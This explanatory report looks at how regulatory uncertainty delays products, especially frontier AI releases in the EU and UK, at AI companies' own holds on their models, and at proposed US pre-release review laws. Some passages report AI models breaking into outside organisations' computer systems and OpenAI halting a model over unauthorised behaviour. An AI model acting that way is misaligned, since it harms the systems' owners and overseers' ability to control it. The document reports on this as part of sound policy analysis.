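| Mild or strict rules, equally likely | $110 million on average | Wait a year |

Uncertainty delays the factory by a year here compared with a firm decision on the halfway rules, although the factory's average value is the same. Certainty about the strict rules would be even worse, because the company would never build the factory. If the factory were worth $105 million under the strict rules, the company would build immediately without knowing which rules were coming. Uncertainty causes the delay only because one of the possible rules is strict enough to ruin the investment, so the harm from uncertainty depends partly on how strict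 the rules might be.

The evidence that uncertainty matters is fairly broad. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite studies linking it to lower research investment, less risk-taking and fewer patents, along with Stern's finding about first-of-their-kind medical devices. Some of this evidence is only loosely related to safety rules. One example, about uncertainty over monetary policy, shows that companies hesitate when the future is unclear, but not that vague safety rules are worse than strict ones. Showing that would require comparing the effects of vague and strict rules in the same industry, which the findings they describe don't do.

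David Willetts, a former British science minister, chairs the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to remove obstacles to new technology. In *Regulation and innovation* (2026), he gives a personal account of what companies have told him. Some doctors would like to use software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. In June 2025 NHS England warned that such software counted as a medical device even if it only produced summaries, but the medicines regulator took a somewhat different view. A clear answer either way would help developers by showing them which evidence to collect.

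Legal clarity could also keep a product off the market. The Highways Act of 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements, and no court has decided whether a delivery robot is a carriage. Willetts says this doubt can deter investors, which is surely true, but Milton Keynes is running pilot projects despite it. If a court ruled that the robots were carriages, the pilots would have to stop unless Parliament changed the law. The law is already clear on purple tomatoes, which a company that grew out of a British research centre developed through genetic modification. Americans can buy them, but shops in Britain can't sell them.

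One way to separate the effects of uncertainty from those of strictness is to change how a rule works without changing its aim. *Enabling Regulation and the Alignment of Regulatory Mechanisms to Accommodate Technological Change* (2026) examines three American transport rules of this kind, including one for small drones. It suggests checking whether more firms enter the market afterwards. This would be useful evidence, but such reforms usually lower paperwork costs as well as making the rules clearer, so an increase wouldn't show how much uncertainty had deterred firms.

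Uncertainty also affects the companies that invent safety equipment, because their customers will buy it only if the government enforces the rule. In California's early efforts to clean up car exhausts, independent companies developed four devices, and carmakers used none of them. According to the Air & Waste Management Association, many of these developers left the field, saying that the state's process was too unreliable to justify the investment. The supplier of General Motors' airbag sensors had a similar problem when the market shrank to 10,000 cars. Postponing a strict rule may help the companies that have to comply with it, but it makes the next deadline less believable to the companies developing the equipment.

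Carmakers have sometimes preferred a stricter rule they could rely on. In the late 1990s the EPA offered them a voluntary programme with tighter emission limits than federal law required. Lee and colleagues report that manufacturers accepted because the agency promised stable rules and aligned federal and Californian standards. Their acceptance is better evidence than a survey because they took on real costs. But we can't tell how much they valued stability alone, because common standards also reduced the burden of meeting different requirements in different states.

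## Has regulation delayed frontier AI models in the EU and the UK?

The GDPR, the European data protection law that seems to have kept some apps off the market, has also delayed some AI models in Europe or kept them out. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 releases of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each model's arrival in the EU and the UK with its arrival in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

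That is nearly one release a month for each company, so the dataset must include many minor versions as well as the models that made headlines.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number of releases this implies | 41 | 27 |
| Share of Meta's releases that came late or never | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, for the web app only | None |

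The American release date is a better baseline than the target dates that critics of permitting have used, because it shows when a company was ready to launch somewhere. But Europeans wouldn't necessarily have got the model on that date without European rules. An American company might launch at home first because it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone at once, or because the model's French is still poor. Comparing release dates would also miss a delay if a company postponed its launch everywhere while its lawyers studied European law.

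GovAI lists 68 delays and non-releases. A model that was late in both the EU and the UK seems to count twice, because the percentages for the two places imply about 41 and 27 cases, which add up to 68. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Another nine mainly had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready. The published summary gives no main cause for the remaining three. Regulation therefore accounts for 82 percent of the cases, or 87 percent if it also caused those three.

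As a rough estimate from these figures, regulation was the main reason that 8 to 11 percent of releases were late or absent in the EU and 4 to 7 percent in the UK, depending on how the 12 other cases divide between the two markets. Markeviciute (2026) writes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that data protection rules are stalling the adoption of AI and have left 11 percent of releases delayed or blocked in Europe. But the 11 percent covers every cause, and the study counted releases rather than how many people or firms used AI.

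The percentages also combine models that came late with models that never came, so they don't show how long Europeans typically waited. Some of the 68 cases probably share a cause, because one dispute with a regulator can hold up several versions of the same model, much as a single notice covered 135 Hawaiian species in the critical habitat study. The GovAI report received extensive feedback but has not gone through formal peer review.

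### Access to the best model

Missing the best available model matters much more than missing a minor update, so GovAI used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable models are, to identify the top-ranked model at each point in time. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. EU users waited once, when Anthropic opened the Claude 3 Opus web app to them 71 days later than to Americans. EU developers could use the model through its API, the connection for building it into other software, as soon as American developers could.

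A software company in Berlin could therefore buy access to Claude 3 Opus for its own product on the first day, but a teacher there had to wait ten weeks to use it on Anthropic's website. The website may have raised harder questions about data protection because Anthropic would be collecting conversations directly from the public. With the API, the company that builds the product takes on part of the responsibility for its users' data.

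A ranking of models can miss differences in the products that companies build with them. Oona Lagercrantz, writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, describes running the same Google search in Washington and Brussels. The search in Washington returned an AI-written summary, while the one in Brussels returned ten links. Google had launched these summaries in the United States in May 2024 and was extending them to more than 100 countries, but not to Europe. A count of models would not show this difference if Europeans could already use the underlying model in another form.

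### Google's Bard and the missing assessment

Google launched Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, in March 2023. By June people could use it in 180 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but not in the EU, according to gHacks' *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again*. Google had planned to open it to EU users within about a week of telling the authorities. Gizmodo's *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns* notes that this left little time to discuss how the company would meet local privacy requirements.

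Google's main data protection regulator in the EU is the Irish Data Protection Commission. Its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the regulator had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. (In such an assessment, a company describes how it will use personal data, the risks to the people concerned and how it will reduce those risks.) Google replied that it had been in touch with regulators about privacy, but it postponed the launch.

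On 13 July Google announced that Bard was coming to the EU. According to the law firm Akin Gump (2023), Google had made changes that let users find out how it used their data, opt out of some uses and decide whether it kept or deleted their conversations. Google also agreed to review the service and report to the Irish regulator three months after the launch.

EU users got Bard about four months after Americans, but only about a month after the date Google had planned. The delay caused by regulation could be closer to either figure. If Google chose June because it needed the spring to prepare for the GDPR, the law may explain most of the four months. If Google was busy with other things until then, the law explains only the last month, and Google could have shortened even that by sending the assessment earlier.

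Although the GDPR doesn't generally require approval before launch, a large company will hesitate to launch over the objections of a regulator that can fine it or order it to stop. The law can therefore work somewhat like pre-market approval for a company that has already attracted the regulator's attention.

### Meta's training data

Meta's dispute with the same regulator was about how it trained its models. In May 2024 Meta sent more than two billion notifications about its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Anyone who objected had to fill in a form. The Irish regulator said the plan violated the GDPR, according to CEPA, and Meta paused it. A Meta spokesperson called the decision "a step backwards for European innovation".

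Meta then withheld its image-reading Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It also sold its smart glasses in Europe without their AI features.

The regulator had objected to a use of data, not to the Llama model, so it isn't obvious why Meta also had to withhold the model. Meta may have feared that the regulator would also object to the data it had already used, or to what the model would do with users' photographs. In an open letter that Meta drafted that September, more than 50 companies argued instead that without European data, models "won't understand or reflect European knowledge, culture or languages". This explains why Meta wanted the posts, but not why Europeans couldn't have the model, since one that is weaker in Italian is still useful to many Italians.

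### Why data protection law came first

GovAI found that data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that any other law, including the EU's AI Act, had delayed or stopped a release. Figueiredo (2026) put this contrast in her title, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

Timing is part of the explanation. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, a month before GovAI's dataset begins. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so they covered the last ten months of the dataset, and the authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. A law that can't yet be enforced will naturally cause fewer delays than one that has been enforced for eight years. The finding is therefore very weak evidence about which of the two laws is the greater obstacle to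 a new model today.

But the GDPR also poses particular difficulties for language models. Developers train them on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet and full of names, opinions and life stories. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and companies and regulators disagreed for years about which basis could cover training. Developers can hardly ask permission from the millions of people whose data they use. Chatbots also collect more personal data when users ask about an illness or a divorce.

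Models that handle pictures, sound or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text-only models. This makes sense because a face or voice identifies a person directly, and bystanders can be recorded without their consent. These legal problems remain even if most users would like the product. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, quotes a Meta vice president who complained that European regulation can slow down even "safety and integrity tools". A privacy rule can therefore delay a product meant to protect people from some other harm.

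Delays have become less common over time. GovAI found no publicly released model that was delayed in or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. Developers did restrict a few powerful models to selected users, but GovAI treats these separately. GovAI suggests that regulators may have clarified how data protection law applies to language models, or that the companies may have grown from research groups into businesses with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere.

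The first explanation would fit Stern's finding that the FDA approved medical devices faster once it had published guidelines. It would also mean that much of the delay came from regulatory uncertainty, which officials could have reduced earlier while keeping the same protection. The second explanation would mean that companies adapted to the existing rules. Both probably happened over the same years, so GovAI's counts can't separate their effects.

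Markeviciute reports that in July 2026 the European Parliament was already considering the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make the data rules easier for AI developers to work with. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told her that policymakers should take late access to models into account when they design and apply rules on AI.

### Why did the UK do better under a similar law?

The UK kept broadly the same data protection law when it left the EU, but fewer models arrived late there than in the EU. GovAI thinks the likely reason is that EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Bard fits this explanation, since British users already had access to the chatbot while the Irish regulator was still waiting for Google's paperwork.

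Comparing two places with similar laws is a good way to separate the effect of a rule's text from the effect of how officials apply it. But the difference here is only about 14 cases, and 12 of the 68 had a main cause other than regulation or no stated cause. If nearly all of those 12 were in the EU, regulation would have affected almost as many releases in the UK as in the EU. This is plausible because missing languages were one of the other causes, and an English-only model is ready for Britain long before it is ready for Poland. GovAI's researchers examined each case and still judged that regulatory barriers appeared greater in the EU. They may well be right, but the headline percentages alone don't establish it.

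Meta could also account for much of the difference. Its rate was 11 percentage points higher in the EU than in the UK, compared with four points for all companies combined. The gap may therefore reflect Meta's dispute with the Irish regulator as much as any general difference between the two systems.

British users sometimes had to wait as well. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in late 2024, and in January 2025 it was still unavailable in the EU and the UK, according to Fortune (2025). The article attributes the delay to European law but offers no evidence that rules out other causes, such as a shortage of chips, which Sora needs in large numbers.

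Britain's better record might not last if it introduced a rule of its own. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that companies may leave the UK market if the government imposes requirements that they don't already meet elsewhere. Data protection was different because companies that had complied with the rules in the EU, a much larger market, had already done most of the work needed to comply in Britain.

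### Do companies withhold products to put pressure on regulators?

According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products on purpose to make voters and businesses angry at the rules, while the companies say they are being cautious because the laws are unclear. GovAI's study relied on public sources, so it can't easily show which explanation is right.

There is some reason to doubt companies' claims that regulation caused these delays. Meta withheld its model in the same year it organised an open letter against the GDPR's restrictions. Companies have also since released many of the delayed products, although the GDPR stayed in force. OpenAI brought its Advanced Voice Mode to the EU, and Apple made its AI features available there to people using a Mac in English. These products could not have arrived so soon if the law had made them impossible.

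However, a cautious company would also launch later if it used the time to change its product or get an answer from the regulator. Google did both with Bard. The Irish regulator confirmed that documents were missing, so this delay was not a bluff.

The delays also look more like caution than protest. Image, audio and video features were delayed more than text, and they involve more personal data. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus off its European website but sold it to European developers from the first day, which would be an unlikely way to put pressure on the EU. Withholding a product also costs a company money, because it gives up European customers for months and rivals can win them in the meantime.

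The difference between the EU and the UK doesn't show whether companies held back out of caution or to influence legislation. A cautious company would hold back more often in the EU, where enforcement was more aggressive. A company trying to influence legislation would also focus on the EU, which was still writing much of its digital law.

Pressure is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 56 cases, but it may have played a part in Meta's. The two motives can coexist, because a company with a real legal worry about a product loses less by using it to make a political point.

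Even a delay that a company chose for political reasons can be attributed to a rule, because without the rule the company would have had nothing to protest. But the remedy would be different, since clearer guidance helps a company that doesn't know what the law requires and does little for one that knows and wants the law changed. If a government gives way to such a company, companies will probably withhold more products.

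Some officials would accept the delays whatever the motive. Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, said that new technologies might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else", in return for products developed to do people good. The waits for Bard and the Claude web app were within that range. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how much people value what they got in return, which in Bard's case was more control over their own conversations. Half a year is also a long time for a frontier model, and Jourová's argument doesn't apply to models that never arrive.

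### The AI Act so far

OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT, is a possible exception to GovAI's finding about the AI Act. The Act bans systems that recognise people's emotions at work or in education, and CEPA describes uncertainty about whether the ban would affect a model that can detect a speaker's emotions. Taylor Wessing says the AI Act was the law cited in OpenAI's case, as the GDPR was in Meta's. OpenAI extended the rollout to the EU in October 2024. The Act was then only a few months old, so if it caused the delay, it did so through uncertainty about how officials would interpret it rather than any action they had taken.

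Apple's case is sometimes added to the list, but it involved competition law rather than privacy or safety law. In June 2024 Apple postponed three AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to let rival services work with its devices, DW reports. Apple said this would create privacy and security risks for its users. GovAI's dataset doesn't include Apple, so the study's finding about other laws doesn't apply to the company.

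The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't seem to have delayed later launches. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU five days later, and Google released Gemini 3 there in November. GovAI's data to May 2026 show no sign of the slowdown that Joel Kaplan of Meta predicted in July 2025, when he warned that the Act's code of practice would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe.

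But the companies may have avoided delay partly by not doing everything the law required. The law requires them to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that neither OpenAI nor Google had published a meaningful summary, only very brief descriptions. Open Future campaigns for openness, so its standard for "meaningful" may be stricter than a regulator's. Even so, if a company launches a model without the required paperwork, the launch date doesn't show how long the paperwork would have taken.

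The authorities gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that even many of the published summaries left out obvious information. For example, most developers named Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, as a source without saying which version they used, although its contents change over time.

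A developer that keeps good records should be able to write such a summary while testing the model, so this disclosure rule need not delay a launch. Figueiredo reports that GovAI's researchers nevertheless expect that enforcing the AI Act could create new barriers. Developers whose summaries were still missing in August will have to publish the information, risk a penalty or keep their next model out of the EU, so their releases are the ones to watch.

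## What else has held back frontier AI models?

GovAI compared European release dates with American ones, so its data can't show a hold that applied everywhere. AI developers placed several such holds on their own models in 2026, and the table lists five that became public. There were probably others, since a company can hold a model back without telling anyone.

| Company that decided | Model | Stage held | Length | Stated cause |
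|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | Release | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No end date reported | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | New frontier models | General release | Until safeguards against misuse improve | Safeguards not good enough |
| Anthropic | Next generation | Training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security and alignment |
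| Anthropic | Any new model that advances the frontier | Internal use for building more capable models | 14 days per model | Slowing AI that improves AI |

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly during security tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents and reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

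Anthropic had held back Mythos before most of these incidents came to light. In April, it called the model too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software developer's blog.

### The delay to Anthropic's next model

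Amodei called for a slowdown in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law and describes what Anthropic is doing without one. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

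Anthropic had planned to start pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models in November, but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei gives two main reasons. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. It also wanted to improve alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. He said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

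Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 technical staff to its alignment, security and safeguards teams, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). They include several of the most senior people who had been working on making models more capable. Dozens of staff had already moved in the preceding months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company is also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights.

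Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of a given length also sets a company back further when it is progressing faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent much of the autumn studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without any progress would lose as much improvement as 12 weeks would have the year before. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which would make the equivalent delay about 8 to 18 weeks.

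But Anthropic still made progress during those six weeks. Its researchers could keep improving models that had already been through pretraining, and could use the chips reserved for the new model for other work. The next model may therefore lose less than six weeks' worth of improvement. It could also lose more, because the people who moved to safety work would otherwise have been helping to build it.

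Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Constantin reports that this delayed some launches. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

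### A trial wait of 14 days

Anthropic's other new measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without human involvement. Amodei says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. During that time, researchers may use the model for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might become longer. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he suggested for a law.

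The wait should delay the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 10 percent faster, the work they do in those 14 days would have taken 12.7 days with it, so they lose about 1.3 days. If it would double their speed, they lose 7 days. The delay is therefore short when each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and longer when AI is speeding up research a lot, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

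The exemption for safety work will be hard to apply. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but may also make it better at writing its successor's code. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't say anyone will check whether the company keeps to the 14 days.

### Can outsiders check the delay?

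The same blog points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time for later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

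The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, is better evidence. In it, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Misleading investors in a prospectus is a legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The reason reported from the prospectus was protecting model weights from theft, and the November essay added alignment.

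So the delay is probably real, but its effect on the next model is unknown. An internal schedule from before the decision would help estimate that effect. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have much the same access as employees, and they may be able to check the schedule.

### Faults, weak security and ordinary lateness

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back a model because of a fault in the model itself. A suspected fault can also delay a release, even if the model turns out to be safe enough. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says he ordered more tests while rivals were preparing their own launches and Anthropic was closing a multibillion-dollar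 funding round. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. If the tests had confirmed the danger, the company's own policy would have required stronger protections before release, or a stopgap such as weakening the model or postponing its launch.

Anthropic attributed both the training delay and the pause on general releases to its own defences, which it thought weren't ready for the next models. Mythos is harder to classify, since a model can be too dangerous for the public if it misbehaves or if it is very good at something harmful. A company can fix misbehaviour by retraining the model, but may need better safeguards for a harmful capability.

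A government can also order a company to withhold a model, for example under export controls, which restrict what technology foreigners may receive. A rule would clearly be the cause of that delay. None of the five holds in the table came from such an order.

The companies didn't blame a shortage of computing power for these holds either, although GovAI found that it was one cause of late releases in Europe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. If chips were scarce in November, Anthropic would have lost less by postponing a training run, because it could have used the chips to serve paying customers. That is a reason to be careful about the company's account, but there is no evidence that a shortage caused the delay.

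Models also run late for technical and commercial reasons. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that November Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked the delay to disappointing results across the industry and mentioned no safety problem or regulation. Anthropic's smaller and cheaper Haiku 3.5 already matched Opus 3, which may have made a new Opus less urgent.

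### Why would a company hold back its own model?

The companies imposed these holds themselves, so unsolved safety problems seem able to delay a frontier model without any rule. Some of the delay under a future law might therefore have happened anyway. For example, if a law had required Anthropic to secure its weights before training the next model, and the company had taken the same six weeks, the law would have added no delay, though critics could still point to the six-week wait.

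But the companies may have had other motives, such as fear of regulation. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that holds back a risky model to avoid this is responding partly to possible future regulation.

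Amodei wants mandatory testing and official power to block models, so he isn't simply trying to keep the government away, but he may still want to influence what the law says. Tech Trenches contrasts the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of very serious harm. The blog also argues that the law Amodei now proposes would suit a rich company better than a new one trying to catch up. If so, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to want the law, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI shelved a model.

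Fear of liability may also lead developers to delay models. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that developers should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. The threat of lawsuits explains delayed releases better than delayed training, because a model can't harm anyone before it is trained. Such a delay would also be less voluntary than it looks, since liability law is already in force.

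Anthropic also has a reputation to protect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic announced the pause amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom it once counted as its closest allies. Amodei says that a reputation for responsible practices helps Anthropic recruit, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. By his account, caution brings some commercial benefit. That doesn't mean the caution is fake, and a company caught faking it would lose the benefit.

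Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, and even weaker evidence of why Anthropic chose it. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. But the company that compiles the MSCI share indexes was also adding the stock that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

The holds on finished models are better evidence of real concern about safety than the 14-day wait. A company that holds back a model it has paid to train gives up revenue immediately, although some customers will keep paying for an older one. According to Amodei, Anthropic also lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos.

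Competition limits how long a company will wait alone. thezvi reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. The November measures go slightly further than that reading suggests. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a worried company might keep going. Its leaders might see an 80 percent chance that things will go well if they build the most powerful AI themselves, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. They would then believe that stopping while the rival continued would make the world less safe.

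This reasoning can justify a short hold even if the safety problem needs a long one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

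## How much delay would frontier AI safety requirements add?

The frontier AI laws that American states and the EU have passed probably add very little delay, because none of them requires developers to wait for official permission to release a model. Several bills in Congress would require developers to wait. The delay would depend mainly on when the official test could start and how many other models were waiting to be tested.

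### Which rules make a release wait?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for their advanced models and to report incidents (Center Forward, 2026). It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

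Illinois went further than California and New York in 2026 with SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SB 315 requires outside evaluation, while the other two states only ask developers to say whether they used it. Outside evaluation could delay a launch if the evaluator has to examine each new model first, but a yearly check of the company's practices won't.

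The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American state laws and a wider range of harms, including violations of people's rights. It doesn't require outside evaluation. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and haven't visibly delayed a release.

Most of the provisions that might have caused delay never became law. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation, but the final texts did not. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The lack of delay under the laws that passed is therefore weak evidence of what a stricter law would do.

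Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but the federal government has held models back anyway. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the administration's request. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". CSIS says that on 12 June the government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for non-US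 citizens.

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government review mandatory. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether a model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish the review in time.

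Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three other proposals, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

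Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to block a model, because only a judge could halt one. The model would also have to pose a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must the release wait? |
|---|---|---|
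| SB 53, California | In force | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Approved | Not for permission, but outside evaluation is compulsory |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | No |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary | Up to 30 days for developers that take part |
| American AI Security Act | In committee | 30 days, or 60 with an extension, plus time to follow recommendations |
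| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Until the model has approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Until the model meets government standards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | No binding standards, but the government could block a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Only if a judge halts the model |
| Amodei's waiting period | Proposed in an essay | No, but 60 to 90 days before the model may help build later ones |

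The next Congress may rewrite all the federal proposals. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says this makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, although both parties support mandatory rules for the most advanced models.

### A release calendar

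Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to run its own tests for six weeks before releasing the model on 12 April. A new law then requires a 30-day outside test as well.

| When the outside test starts | When it ends | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, alongside the developer's own tests | 31 March | 12 April | None |
| 1 March, with a 30-day extension | 30 April | 30 April | 18 days |
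| 22 March, halfway through the developer's tests | 21 April | 21 April | 9 days |
| 12 April, after the developer's tests | 12 May | 12 May | 30 days |
| 12 April, with a 30-day extension | 11 June | 11 June | 60 days |

The same 30-day test can therefore add no delay or a month's delay. A developer that complains of a 30-day delay may be right, but only if the test couldn't have started earlier.

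If outside testing starts on 1 March, the model may change over the next six weeks as developers use their own test results to retrain it and strengthen its safeguards. The outsiders might then be testing a version that nobody will release. If the law requires them to test the finished version, they can hardly start before April. As a compromise, they could test early for dangerous capabilities, which late changes may not affect much, and check the safeguards at the end. A five-day final check would delay the release by five days.

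The current US review may not overlap much with developers' own testing. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says company employees face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review. If those limits apply to the developer's own testing, even a voluntary review could delay a release by most of a month.

The delay can also last longer than the test's time limit. Suppose the NSA finds a serious fault on day 30 and the developer takes three weeks to fix it. Without the law, the developer might have found the fault itself and spent the same three weeks fixing it, in which case the law didn't add to the delay. If the developer would instead have released the faulty model, the law did cause the delay, but the test is meant to prevent such releases.

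The delay wouldn't necessarily build up from one model to the next. If a developer releases a model every two months and each is a month late, it still releases one every two months. Customers get each model a month later than they otherwise would, but that delay grows only if the reviews can't overlap or the developer has to wait for one model's approval before working on the next.

### What happens when reviewers are busy

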